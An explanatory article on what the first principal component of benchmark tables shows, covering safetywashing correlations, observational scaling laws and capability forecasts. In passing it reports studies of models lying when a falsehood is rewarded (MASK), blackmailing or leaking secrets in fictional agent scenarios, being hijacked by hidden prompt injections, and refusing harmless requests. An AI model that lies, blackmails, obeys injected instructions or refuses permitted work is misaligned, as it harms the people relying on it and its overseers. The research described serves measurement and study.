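A skill that varies between models can look like noise if too few benchmarks measure it. If m benchmarks measure a skill unrelated to everything else in the table, and each pair of them has correlation r, they produce a component with an eigenvalue of 1 + (m−1)r. With a correlation of 0.5, one benchmark gives an eigenvalue of 1, two give 1.5 and three give 2. Only three benchmarks would exceed the threshold of 1.57 for a second component in Zhu's data. A table with a single test of an unusual skill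 will therefore tend to look one-dimensional even if the skill is real.

Epoch AI's general index, for example, includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cybersecurity index. Before that, anyone using the general index to judge a model's hacking ability had to assume that this ability rises with skills such as mathematics and ordinary programming.

Other gaps are harder to fill because good tests do not exist yet. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and Griffiths (2026) list abilities they consider important to human intelligence but largely absent from AI benchmarks, including metacognition (judging one's own thinking), lifelong learning, cognitive flexibility and emotional intelligence. They also list common-sense reasoning, which is more debatable because HellaSwag and Winogrande were meant to test it. However, passing those tests may require only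 a small part of what people mean by common sense.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current capabilities as "jagged": the same systems do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. They also do worse in languages that are rare in their training data and with unfamiliar interfaces. The ADeLe Team considers this jaggedness inconsistent with the claim that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities. That is a fair objection to equating the number of components with the number of abilities, but PC-1 can still be a good summary of a particular table. A component can explain 80% of the variance in that table even if models fail at tasks the table does not contain.

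The ADeLe Team instead defines the capabilities first. Its scheme rates how much a task demands of each of 18 capabilities, including attention, metacognition and knowledge of different sciences. Unlike PCA, these ratings can show that a set of benchmarks barely tests a capability even if every model has the same score on it. But people must choose the list, and any capability they leave out will also be missing from the profile.

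## Can it show whether a safety benchmark only tracks capability?

PC-1 can show that a safety benchmark ranks a given set of models in nearly the same order as general capability does. This matters because a developer could then raise the safety score just by training a bigger model. PC-1 can't show that the property the benchmark is meant to measure is nothing more than capability, and the result can change with a different set of models.

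Ren and colleagues introduced this use of PC-1 as a check on what they call safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety gains.

### How the capability correlation works

Ren and colleagues built PC-1 from twelve standardised capability benchmarks, separately for 27 base and 26 chat models. They ran the same models on dozens of safety benchmarks and reversed the scale wherever a higher score meant a less safe model. The capability correlation is the rank correlation between the models' scores on a safety benchmark and their PC-1 scores.

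To compute a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ), one ranks the models on each measure and correlates the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. If two measures rank five models identically except for one pair of neighbours, Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so their 78.7% means a ρ of 0.787, not a share of anything.

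They also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The table gives some of the correlations, in per cent. A positive number means that more capable models, or models trained with more compute, tend to score as safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | PC-1, chat models | PC-1, base models | Compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
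| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 88.8 | 90.5 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 70.3 | 81.6 |
| ANLI | Logical inference on deliberately tricky sentences | 81.5 | 74.5 | 86.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 69.7 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two answers | 62.1 | – | 61.5 |
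| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2 | 14.1 | 34.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5 | −31.6 | 2.8 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −31.4 | −79.2 | −15.2 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3 | 30.8 | −17.5 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text adventure games | −49.9 | −48.3 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8 | −65.6 | −66.8 |
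| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 | −92.5 | −91.1 |

The compute figures mostly agree with the capability figures, but they add little independent confirmation because PC-1 and compute rank the base models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 96.5%.

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlate highly with capability. The Center for AI Safety, where most of these researchers worked, made a stronger claim in its review of 2024, that most benchmarks, even safety benchmarks, correlate highly with capability.

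### Which correlations count as high?

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the mean correlation between pairs of their capability benchmarks is 67.5% for chat models. MT-Bench's correlation with the capability score is higher than that mean, so by that standard it looks like a capability test.

The comparison is not quite fair, because 67.5% is a correlation between two single benchmarks and the figures in the table are correlations with a combination of twelve. A combination is less noisy, so correlations with it are higher. A new benchmark that correlated at 0.675 with each of the twelve would correlate with their equally weighted sum at

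12 × 0.675 / √(12 + 132 × 0.675) ≈ 0.81

We would therefore expect about 81% for a thirteenth capability benchmark. ETHICS, ANLI, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are all close to that. Chatbot Arena is well below it, so users' votes probably reflect something besides the abilities the twelve benchmarks measure.

The 40% cutoff is a convention, and 26 models are too few to apply it strictly. Even if the models were independent, an observed correlation of 40% would have a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 68%, and they are not independent, since eight of the chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. The data therefore can't really distinguish Discrim-Eval, at 33.2%, from AdvGLUE++ (a set of language tasks with altered wording), at 45.8%.

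The large contrasts are more reliable, and some appear within a single area of safety. In robustness, ANLI scores track capability, but resistance to jailbreaks does not, whether people write the attacks (a correlation of −31.4%) or an algorithm generates them (−28.4%). In bias testing, the BBQ benchmark has ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the text doesn't say, and disambiguated ones, where the text contains the answer. Scores on the disambiguated questions correlate with capability at 76.8%, because answering them is ordinary reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a safety metric.

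Calibration shows how the choice of metric alone can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what turned out to be true. It splits into the squared calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a second term of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better Brier score. Among chat models, the Brier score on MMLU correlates at 95.5% with MMLU accuracy, and the calibration error alone at only 20.1%. (These two figures use accuracy on the same questions, not PC-1.)

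### What a high or low correlation can't settle

A correlation of 80% leaves 36% of the variance in the ranks unexplained. More importantly, it describes existing models, and developers may have made the more capable ones safer on purpose. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, raised this objection. More capable models tend to come out later, when more safety research is available, so the two scores could rise together even if capability did not improve safety.

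This matters because the post advises leaving highly correlated properties to capability researchers and working on the others. That advice is sound if a property improves because bigger models understand more, but if it improves because developers work on it for each release, it will stop improving when they take the advice. One of the paper's authors replied that the correlations are not evidence of a causal link and may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist with scale.

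Even when a benchmark's scores correlate very strongly with capability, a separate technique may still be able to improve them, as with WMDP. Its score is the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge, reversed, so it is almost a pure capability test. Ren and colleagues still recommend it as a target for safety research, because methods such as unlearning aim to remove that knowledge while leaving the model's other abilities intact. They treat a correlation of −88% as favorable and one of +82% as a warning. That distinction makes sense for judging whether scale alone would raise the score, but not for judging whether the benchmark measures something other than capability.

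The obvious way to test a safety technique is to apply it to a fixed model and see whether the benchmark score changes. Ren and colleagues accept that this controls for capability, but they doubt that researchers would keep to it as a norm, because they have dropped such norms before. They prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability, as calibration error does.

A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of about zero. Scores on MACHIAVELLI differed little between models, so small chance variations could affect their ranking.

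The spread of scores also matters, even when they correlate highly with PC-1. If the best and worst models are only two points apart, nobody can advertise much progress by scaling up. Another commenter therefore suggested reporting both the correlation and how much a benchmark's scores vary. An author agreed that this would have been a more natural way to make the paper's point about a benchmark's "slope", or how steeply its scores rise with capability.

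### How much depends on the models

Ren and colleagues' own results differ between base and chat models. The correlation for human-written jailbreaks is −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Base models have had no training to refuse requests, so the more capable ones probably just comply more competently. The correlations for CrowS-Pairs and the ambiguous BBQ questions even change sign between base and chat models.

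A few models can be enough to change the verdict. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, list results for 18 models on GPQA and on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. From those figures, one can calculate the rank correlation between GPQA score and safety for different selections of models:

| Models included | Number | Rank correlation |
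|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 0.11 |
| Without Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 0.46 |
| Without the three Mistral models | 15 | −0.28 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku are weak on GPQA but have the two best safety scores on AgentHarm. Leaving them out moves the benchmark across the 40% line. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can look safe because it can't complete the task.

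The commenter who raised the point about release dates also warned that someone could make a benchmark look independent of capability by including more models with safety training. The author answered that the method makes most sense within one class of models, meaning those built with the same mix of training techniques, or even one family. This restriction is reasonable, but it leaves fewer models and so makes each correlation less certain.

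The choice of capability index seems to matter less. When asked why the paper used PC-1 instead of an average, the author said PC-1 was a more principled way to set the weights but expected an average to give very similar results.

### Safety benchmarks since 2025

Three later studies examine the same question without using PC-1. In March 2025, much the same group published *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to separate honesty from knowledge. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask it neutral questions to find out what it believes about the same point. A model that contradicts its stated belief counts as lying, even if that belief is wrong. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with the accuracy of the beliefs and at −59.9% with honesty.

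This supports the earlier suspicion that tests like TruthfulQA mostly measure knowledge. But the scoring may explain part of the negative figure, because a model without a consistent belief can't lie under this definition, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often. *The MASK Benchmark* also reports an experiment that a correlation can't replace. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2 points without changing the model.

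Wang and colleagues studied agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores as their main measure of capability. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its main metric, F1, correlates at 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels safe correlates at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. F1 has a worse problem than its link to capability, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

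They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. In the original sample of 21 models, more capable models tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. The change is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that newer models behave differently. Resistance to jailbreaks had almost no correlation with capability in the original sample (0.08) and a modest one in the larger sample (0.34).

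The developer seems to matter more than capability here. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking ranks and over half in the jailbreak ranks. In a public competition to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions, robustness also depended more on model family and training than on capability (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

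*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check on the 2024 findings. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, removed those that were saturated or whose answer format caused errors, and compared the remaining 48 pair by pair in the main analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of their own kind. Overall accuracy on BBQ, which combines the ambiguous and disambiguated questions, behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

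OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, was an exception to this pattern. It was much closer to similar benchmarks than to any group of capability tests. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single "safety" score would hide this trade-off.

The main patterns were the same for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, so the overlap between safety and capability benchmarks is not limited to the older models that Ren and colleagues tested. But the overlap may partly reflect answer format. Benchmarks with the same format tended to correlate, and in a joint analysis a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). Nearly all the capability benchmarks behind Ren and colleagues' PC-1 have fixed correct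 answers, as do ETHICS and TruthfulQA, while the jailbreak tests rely on a judge to assess free text. This difference in format could explain some of the contrast between tests of knowing what is right and tests of resisting misuse.

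## Can it predict performance on tasks outside the table?

Principal components can predict a model's performance on many tasks outside the score matrix, usually better than training compute can. But the most thoroughly tested method uses three components. PC-1 alone also predicts better than compute on most of the tasks researchers tried, but its errors are larger than with three components, and it fails completely on one task.

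Ruan and colleagues call their method observational scaling laws. They use weaker models to fit a curve that relates benchmark scores to scores on a new task. They then apply the curve to the benchmark scores of stronger models to predict how those models will do on the task. The method requires no new training because it uses data from public models.

### The three equations

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's score on a task directly to its training compute. If Y is the score, from 0 to 1, and C is the compute, a common form is

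logit(Y) = a + b log C

The constants a and b differ between model families, and most families have only three to five models, too few to fit both reliably. Observational scaling laws avoid this problem by relating compute to a few capabilities, and those capabilities to task performance. The first relationship may differ between families, but the second is the same for all of them.

The first equation describes each benchmark score as a weighted sum of three capabilities:

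Bᵢⱼ ≈ γ₁ⱼSᵢ₁ + γ₂ⱼSᵢ₂ + γ₃ⱼSᵢ₃

Here Bᵢⱼ is model i's centred score on benchmark j. The capabilities Sᵢ₁, Sᵢ₂ and Sᵢ₃ are the model's scores on the first three principal components, and the γs are the components' weights.

The second equation relates each capability k to compute within a family f:

Sᵢₖ ≈ θ log Cᵢ + ν

The slope θ and the intercept ν depend on the model family and the capability. A family with a larger θ for a capability gains more of it from each tenfold increase in compute.

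The third equation predicts the score on the new task:

Yᵢ ≈ hσ(β₁Sᵢ₁ + β₂Sᵢ₂ + β₃Sᵢ₃ + α) + (1 − h)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The βs measure how much the task depends on each capability, α shifts the curve sideways, and h, which must lie between 0.8 and 1, allows for a floor above zero. None of these constants depends on the model family, so the method assumes that two models with the same three component scores will do equally well on the new task, regardless of who built them or how they were trained.

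A prediction needs only the first and third equations, not the model's compute.

One of the published formulas predicts GSM8K scores under chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked solutions and the model reasons step by step before answering. Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from the input benchmarks for this test. With the component weights converted back into benchmark weights, the formula is

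logit(Y) = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

ARC-C consists of school science questions, and XWinograd tests, in several languages, whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. For Llama-2-70B, which was not used in the fitting, the right-hand side is 0.42, so the predicted score is σ(0.42), or 60%.

### PC-1 and compute within a family

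The second equation holds well for PC-1. Ruan and colleagues plot PC-1 against the logarithm of compute for twelve model families, and a straight line fits each family with an R² of at least 0.94. The table shows six of these families.

| Family | Models | PC-1 gain per tenfold compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 4 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2 | 3 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
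| Falcon | 4 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Pythia | 8 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| OPT | 8 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

The perfect fit for Llama-2 is weak evidence, because a line has two adjustable constants and the family has only three models. The fits for Pythia and OPT are better evidence, because each family has eight models.

Families also differ in PC-1 at the same compute. At 10²³ FLOP, the fitted lines give 0.34 for Qwen1.5 and −0.13 for BLOOM, so a single curve of PC-1 against compute for all families would fit much less well than the separate lines.

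The weakest families have the flattest lines, and less efficient use of compute is probably not the only reason. GSM8K and MMLU have the two largest weights in PC-1 (0.55 and 0.45), and weak models score close to the floor on both, so extra compute has little effect on PC-1 until a family scores above that floor. If this explanation is right, the true relation between compute and PC-1 bends upwards, and a line fitted to small models would underestimate PC-1 for larger ones.

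The second and third components follow compute less consistently. For PC-2, R² is 0.99 in the Pythia family and 0.00 in Falcon, and as compute grows, PC-2 moves in opposite directions in Pythia and Llama-2. The equations allow this because each family has its own slope, but it is hard to describe PC-2 as something that increases with compute.

### Llama-2-equivalent compute

Component scores have no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert them into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match a given model on a given task. The conversion has three steps:

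1. Calculate P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α, the sum inside the S-shaped curve, for every model.
2. Fit the line P = w log₁₀ C + b to the Llama-2 models only.
3. For any other model, solve that line for C, which gives an equivalent compute of 10^((P − b)/w).

For GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, the line is P = 2.04 log₁₀ C − 5.53, with C in units of 10²¹ FLOP. Llama-2-70B has P = 0.42, which corresponds to 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 8.4 × 10²³ that Meta used. For Phi-1.5, the line gives 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about 250 times its actual training compute of 1.2 × 10²¹ (which excludes the compute used to generate its synthetic training text).

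The conversion assumes that the Llama-2 line continues far beyond the three models that define it. The fitted curve for AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, reaches 50% at 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 400 times the compute of the largest Llama-2 model. Nobody knows whether a Llama-2 model trained with that much compute would score 50%.

Equivalent compute also depends on the task, because each task has its own βs. The published formula for three-digit subtraction makes Phi-1.5 equivalent to a Llama-2 model trained with 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of the figure for GSM8K. Equivalent compute is a convenient label for the horizontal axis of a graph, but it isn't a general rating of a model's efficiency.

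### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

In the standard test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then used them to predict the scores of the 30 stronger models.

They began with four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled "emergent" in 2022, meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. The tasks are unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, the standard compute cutoff left many near-perfect models in the fitting set, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its standard value and removed GSM8K from the inputs.

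They also predicted GSM8K scores with plain prompts, with chain-of-thought, and with chain-of-thought plus self-consistency, which samples five solutions and takes the most common answer.

The tests on agent tasks used AgentBench and a similar collection, AgentBoard. The best-scoring 10% of models were held out, rather than those with the most compute, because compute was unknown for some commercial models. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard.

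The next table gives the typical errors (RMSE), in percentage points, on the held-out models, calculated from the published mean squared errors. The compute column uses one S-shaped curve for all model families.

| Task | Compute | PC-1 alone | Two components | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Persian questions | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 60 | 13 | 22 |
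| 2-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 23 | 11 | 18 |
| GSM8K, plain prompts | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 19 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| GSM8K, with self-consistency | 19 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| AgentBench | – | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| AgentBoard | – | 14 | 4 | 6 | 13 |

With three components, the errors are smaller than with compute on all seven tasks that allow the comparison, often by more than half.

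The compute baseline is easy to beat, though, because it ignores differences between families. When Ruan and colleagues fitted a compute curve to Qwen1.5 models alone, it predicted the scores of that family's larger models to within about 2 points on word unscrambling and 7 on Persian questions. Few families have enough models to fit such a curve. Ruan and colleagues put the minimum at about five, and even with that many, accuracy varied by task.

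The results on the "emergent" tasks suggest that some apparent jumps appear because too few models were tested. In the fitted curve for subtraction, scores rise from 10% to 90% while equivalent compute grows about sixfold. A family whose models are ten times apart in compute could go from failing to scoring almost perfectly in one step, even though the curve is smooth. With dozens of models from different families, some fall on the steep part of the curve and make its shape visible.

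The agent results depend on very few models. The AgentBoard error is for GPT-4 alone. On AgentBench, holding out the best 20% of models instead of the best 10% raised the error from about 1 point to 8, and the predictions tended to be too low.

### Predicting the benefit of a prompting method

The same approach can estimate whether a technique will help stronger models more than weaker ones. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it. The gap between the curves is the predicted gain. These are the gains on GSM8K at two levels of Llama-2-equivalent compute, calculated from the published curves:

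| Technique | Gain at 10²³ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought instead of plain prompts | 12 points (7% to 19%) | 46 points (18% to 64%) |
| Five samples instead of one, both with chain-of-thought | 4 points (16% to 20%) | 11 points (58% to 70%) |

A researcher who tried chain-of-thought only on small models would therefore have seriously underestimated it.

Testing a new technique on 47 models is still expensive, so the researchers looked for a smaller set that covers the range of component scores well. With 12 models chosen this way, the error for chain-of-thought was 11 points, compared with 7 for all 47. They tried only one random set of 12, which gave an error of about 23 points.

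### How well PC-1 does alone

PC-1 predicts performance better than compute on five of the seven tasks that have a compute baseline. It does worse than compute on word unscrambling, and it fails to predict three-digit subtraction. Its typical error on subtraction is 60 points, because the fitted curve stayed low while the stronger models got most answers right.

Adding PC-2 doesn't improve predictions of subtraction performance; all the improvement comes from PC-3. In the resulting formula, XWinograd has a weight of 34 and HumanEval 20, while Winogrande, another pronoun test, has −8. There is no obvious reason why understanding pronouns in several languages should help a model subtract. The formula probably relies on some accidental difference between the model families in the fitting set. It worked on the stronger models, but it is weak evidence about what subtraction requires.

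Adding a fourth component made the errors larger on eight of the nine tasks and left them about the same on the ninth, Persian questions, because each extra weight lets the formula fit more quirks of the weaker models. Ruan and colleagues chose three components because three cover about 97% of the variance and gave the best results in most experiments. Choosing the number partly by its test results makes the reported errors slightly optimistic.

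They also varied the cutoff, so that the test set ranged from 60% of the models down to 5%. They made eleven comparisons, one for each GSM8K prompting method and two for each "emergent" task. Averaged over the cutoffs, PC-1 alone had a smaller error than compute in eight of the eleven, and three components did in ten. Three components had a larger error than compute only on Persian questions with a cutoff based on compute, where their error was one of the largest of all the predictors and that of PC-1 alone was the smallest. When few of the weaker models score above chance, there is little information for fitting three weights, so a single component is safer.

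### Where three components failed

Three components did not always beat the simpler predictors. On BIG-Bench Hard with chain-of-thought prompting, the error was 10 points when predicting from the components and 6 when predicting from compute. Ruan and colleagues suggest that compute does well here because averaging the score over many tasks cancels out some of the noise.

The components also predicted three-digit subtraction less accurately than compute did at the standard cutoff, with an error of 18 points compared with 5. This was meant to be the easy version of the test, because many models in the fitting set already had near-perfect scores.

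The largest error was on a task in which models write words in the phonetic alphabet. Predictions from the components were off by about 31 points, roughly the same as those from a curve based on parameter count, while those from compute were off by 65. Ruan and colleagues think their benchmarks may not cover the skills this task requires. An analyst would discover such a gap only by testing strong models on the task itself.

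### Predictions registered in advance

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas so that they could not adjust them later. In September, they checked the formulas on 20 models released since then, from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B. The table shows the errors from the updated plots, again in percentage points.

| Task | Compute | Three components |
|---|---|---|
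| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Persian questions | 14 | 6 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |
| GSM8K, plain prompts | 9 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 21 | 8 |
| GSM8K, with self-consistency | 21 | 8 |

The components kept their advantage on every task. The error rose most clearly on GSM8K with plain prompts, from 3 points to 5.

This was a fair test of whether the formulas still hold for new models, but it did not forecast the performance of models that did not yet exist. The formulas need benchmark scores, which are only available after a model is trained and tested, whereas compute is known in advance. Forecasting a future model's score from its release date is a separate problem, because it also requires forecasting the component scores.

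Ruan and colleagues also fitted new formulas for three harder benchmarks, with similar results. The errors were 3 points on GPQA (compared with 5 when predicting from compute), 5 on the hardest level of MATH (compared with 11) and 4 on BIG-Bench Hard (compared with 16). They left out two other benchmarks, IFEval and MuSR, because hardly any existing open models scored above a trivial level on them. The method can't predict performance on a task until at least some of the weaker models have started to succeed at it.

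### Limits of the method

Ruan and colleagues list several limits, including that the method can't guide pretraining decisions the way ordinary scaling laws do. It can estimate how finished models will do on a new task, but it can't estimate how many parameters or how much text a developer should use for the next model. They suggest that developers could try out changes in architecture or data on small models, using PC-1 as the target, but they did not test this.

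Contamination is another limit. If a model saw benchmark questions during training, its component scores will be too high, and so will its predicted score on a new task. The second equation also assumes that all models in a family turn compute into capability at the same rate, which is doubtful if the developer improved the training recipe between sizes.

Preparing models for a test can cause a similar problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), drawing on work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, notes that training on test tasks can make performance look more predictable while introducing effects that depend on when a model was released. A formula fitted to models released before developers began preparing for GSM8K could therefore mispredict the performance of later ones.

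The experiments also used little computation at answer time, sampling at most five solutions per question. Their newest models predate o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released in September 2024. A reasoning model's score depends on how long it works on each problem, so the same model can have several sets of component scores. The best evidence on such models is Zhu's test on four economic benchmarks, which treated each reasoning setting as a separate configuration. It found that a plain average of the other benchmarks predicted most of the variance.

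### A test by another researcher

In Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, five principal components predicted performance better than parameter count did on all 19 held-out subtasks.

But accuracy varied widely. The mean squared error, in squared logits, was 0.09 for questions about a table of penguins and 10.09 for questions about when a person could have fit another activity into their day. The larger figure is a root-mean-square error of about 3.2 logits, which is the difference between a predicted score of 50% and an actual score of 96%. All the subtasks came from the same collection and used similar answer formats, so predicting performance on a different kind of task would probably be harder.

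### Predicting a model before anyone trains it

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tackle the case that observational scaling laws leave out. A developer has trained a small model and wants to know how a larger one from the same family would score. Their model also assumes that a few hidden skills determine all the benchmark scores, but it estimates the skills from the size of the model and the amount of training text:

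skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t)

Here, s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. The intercept α differs between families and measures how efficiently a family turns resources into that skill. The βs are the same for every family. A weighted sum of the skills then passes through an S-shaped curve to give each benchmark score.

Because all families share the βs, only a new family's intercepts are unknown, and one small model is enough to estimate them. Separating s from t also lets two models with the same compute differ in skill. In the fitted version with three skills, reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depends strongly on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

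Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method, *Sloth*, on 12 benchmarks by leaving out one model family at a time, except for its smallest model. The rival methods included one adapted from Ruan and colleagues, which predicts the principal components from compute and converts them into benchmark scores. *Sloth* was often more accurate than the rivals. It also did as well as or better than a version of itself that treated every benchmark as a separate skill, which suggests that the correlations between benchmarks help prediction.

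They also used the estimated skills to predict performance on tasks outside the table. The method predicted the HumanEval scores of both versions of Llama-3-70B, which had been left out of the fitting, with what they call decent accuracy. For AgentBench, they had to drop the family intercepts to avoid overfitting.

Their experiment with repeated sampling comes closest to predicting the effect of heavy computation at the time of answering. It estimates p, the chance that a model solves a particular mathematics problem in one attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

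1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The method averages this over all the problems. It has to estimate p separately for each problem because using an average success rate can be very misleading. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. In ten attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 10% chance of solving the second, so the average is 55%. Using the mean success rate of 25.5% for both problems would give 95%.

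Maia Polo and colleagues fitted this model to seven language models, and it predicted the performance of three larger ones from the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families well. But independent attempts are much simpler than the long chains of reasoning in later models, so this result does not show that the method would work for those models.

In most cases, the method still needs data from at least one model in the family. Its most accurate version uses flexible curves that may predict poorly for models very unlike those in the data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the same two ideas, that families differ and that hidden capabilities account for the correlations between benchmarks.

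### Methods without principal components

Some methods predict missing scores directly from patterns in the score matrix, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) compares two of them. Matrix factorisation represents each model and each task as a short list of numbers and combines the lists to estimate the score. Neural collaborative filtering uses a neural network to learn how to combine them. The neural method predicted scores more accurately, but for ranks it did better on one accuracy measure (85% against 83%) and worse on the other (42% against 44%). BenchPress, the 2026 method for filling gaps in a matrix of 133 benchmarks, also predicts scores from patterns in the matrix.

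These methods suit a table with many missing scores, whereas ordinary PCA requires filling those in first. Like observational scaling laws, they still need some results on the task being predicted.

Many developers who can see inside a training run instead try to predict task scores from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that a simple linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. They did not test principal components, but observational scaling laws also assume the same curve shape for every task, so the same warning probably applies.

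*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend a model's accuracy curve from the model's results earlier in training and its losses on individual tokens. The method doesn't assume that the curve has a fixed shape. Across 66 tasks, its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws, and it also worked on model families that were not in the network's training data. It needs saved versions of a model from different stages of training. Developers of commercial models rarely release these, so outsiders predicting how such a model will do on a new task mostly have only its benchmark scores.

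## How well does it forecast later model generations?

In a small historical test, PC-1 predicted the scores of later models with a typical error of about 8 percentage points, which was better than extrapolating from release dates alone. Most of these predictions were only a short way ahead. The same researchers later published forecasts for 2026, but based them on a different measure of capability, so the outcomes are only indirect evidence about PC-1.

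Observational scaling laws need the new model's benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues get around this by forecasting PC-1 first.

### The two-step method

The method works as follows:

1. Fit a straight line to the PC-1 scores of frontier models over time: PC-1 = a + bt, where t is the release date.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve from PC-1 to the target benchmark, as Ruan and colleagues do: score = σ(c × PC-1 + d).
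3. Use the line to find PC-1 at a future date, and the curve to turn that into a benchmark score.

A forecaster can fit the line against the logarithm of training compute instead of the date, but then has to guess how much compute future models will use.

A model is on the "frontier" if its PC-1 score was higher than that of every model released before it. The first step uses only these models, so the forecast is for the best model available on a given date, and a typical new release will do worse.

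This rule makes the trend look much tidier. For frontier models, the line explains over 91% of the variance in PC-1. In Zhu's data, which include weaker models, release date explains only about half of the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Part of the difference arises automatically because a series of record scores can only go up.

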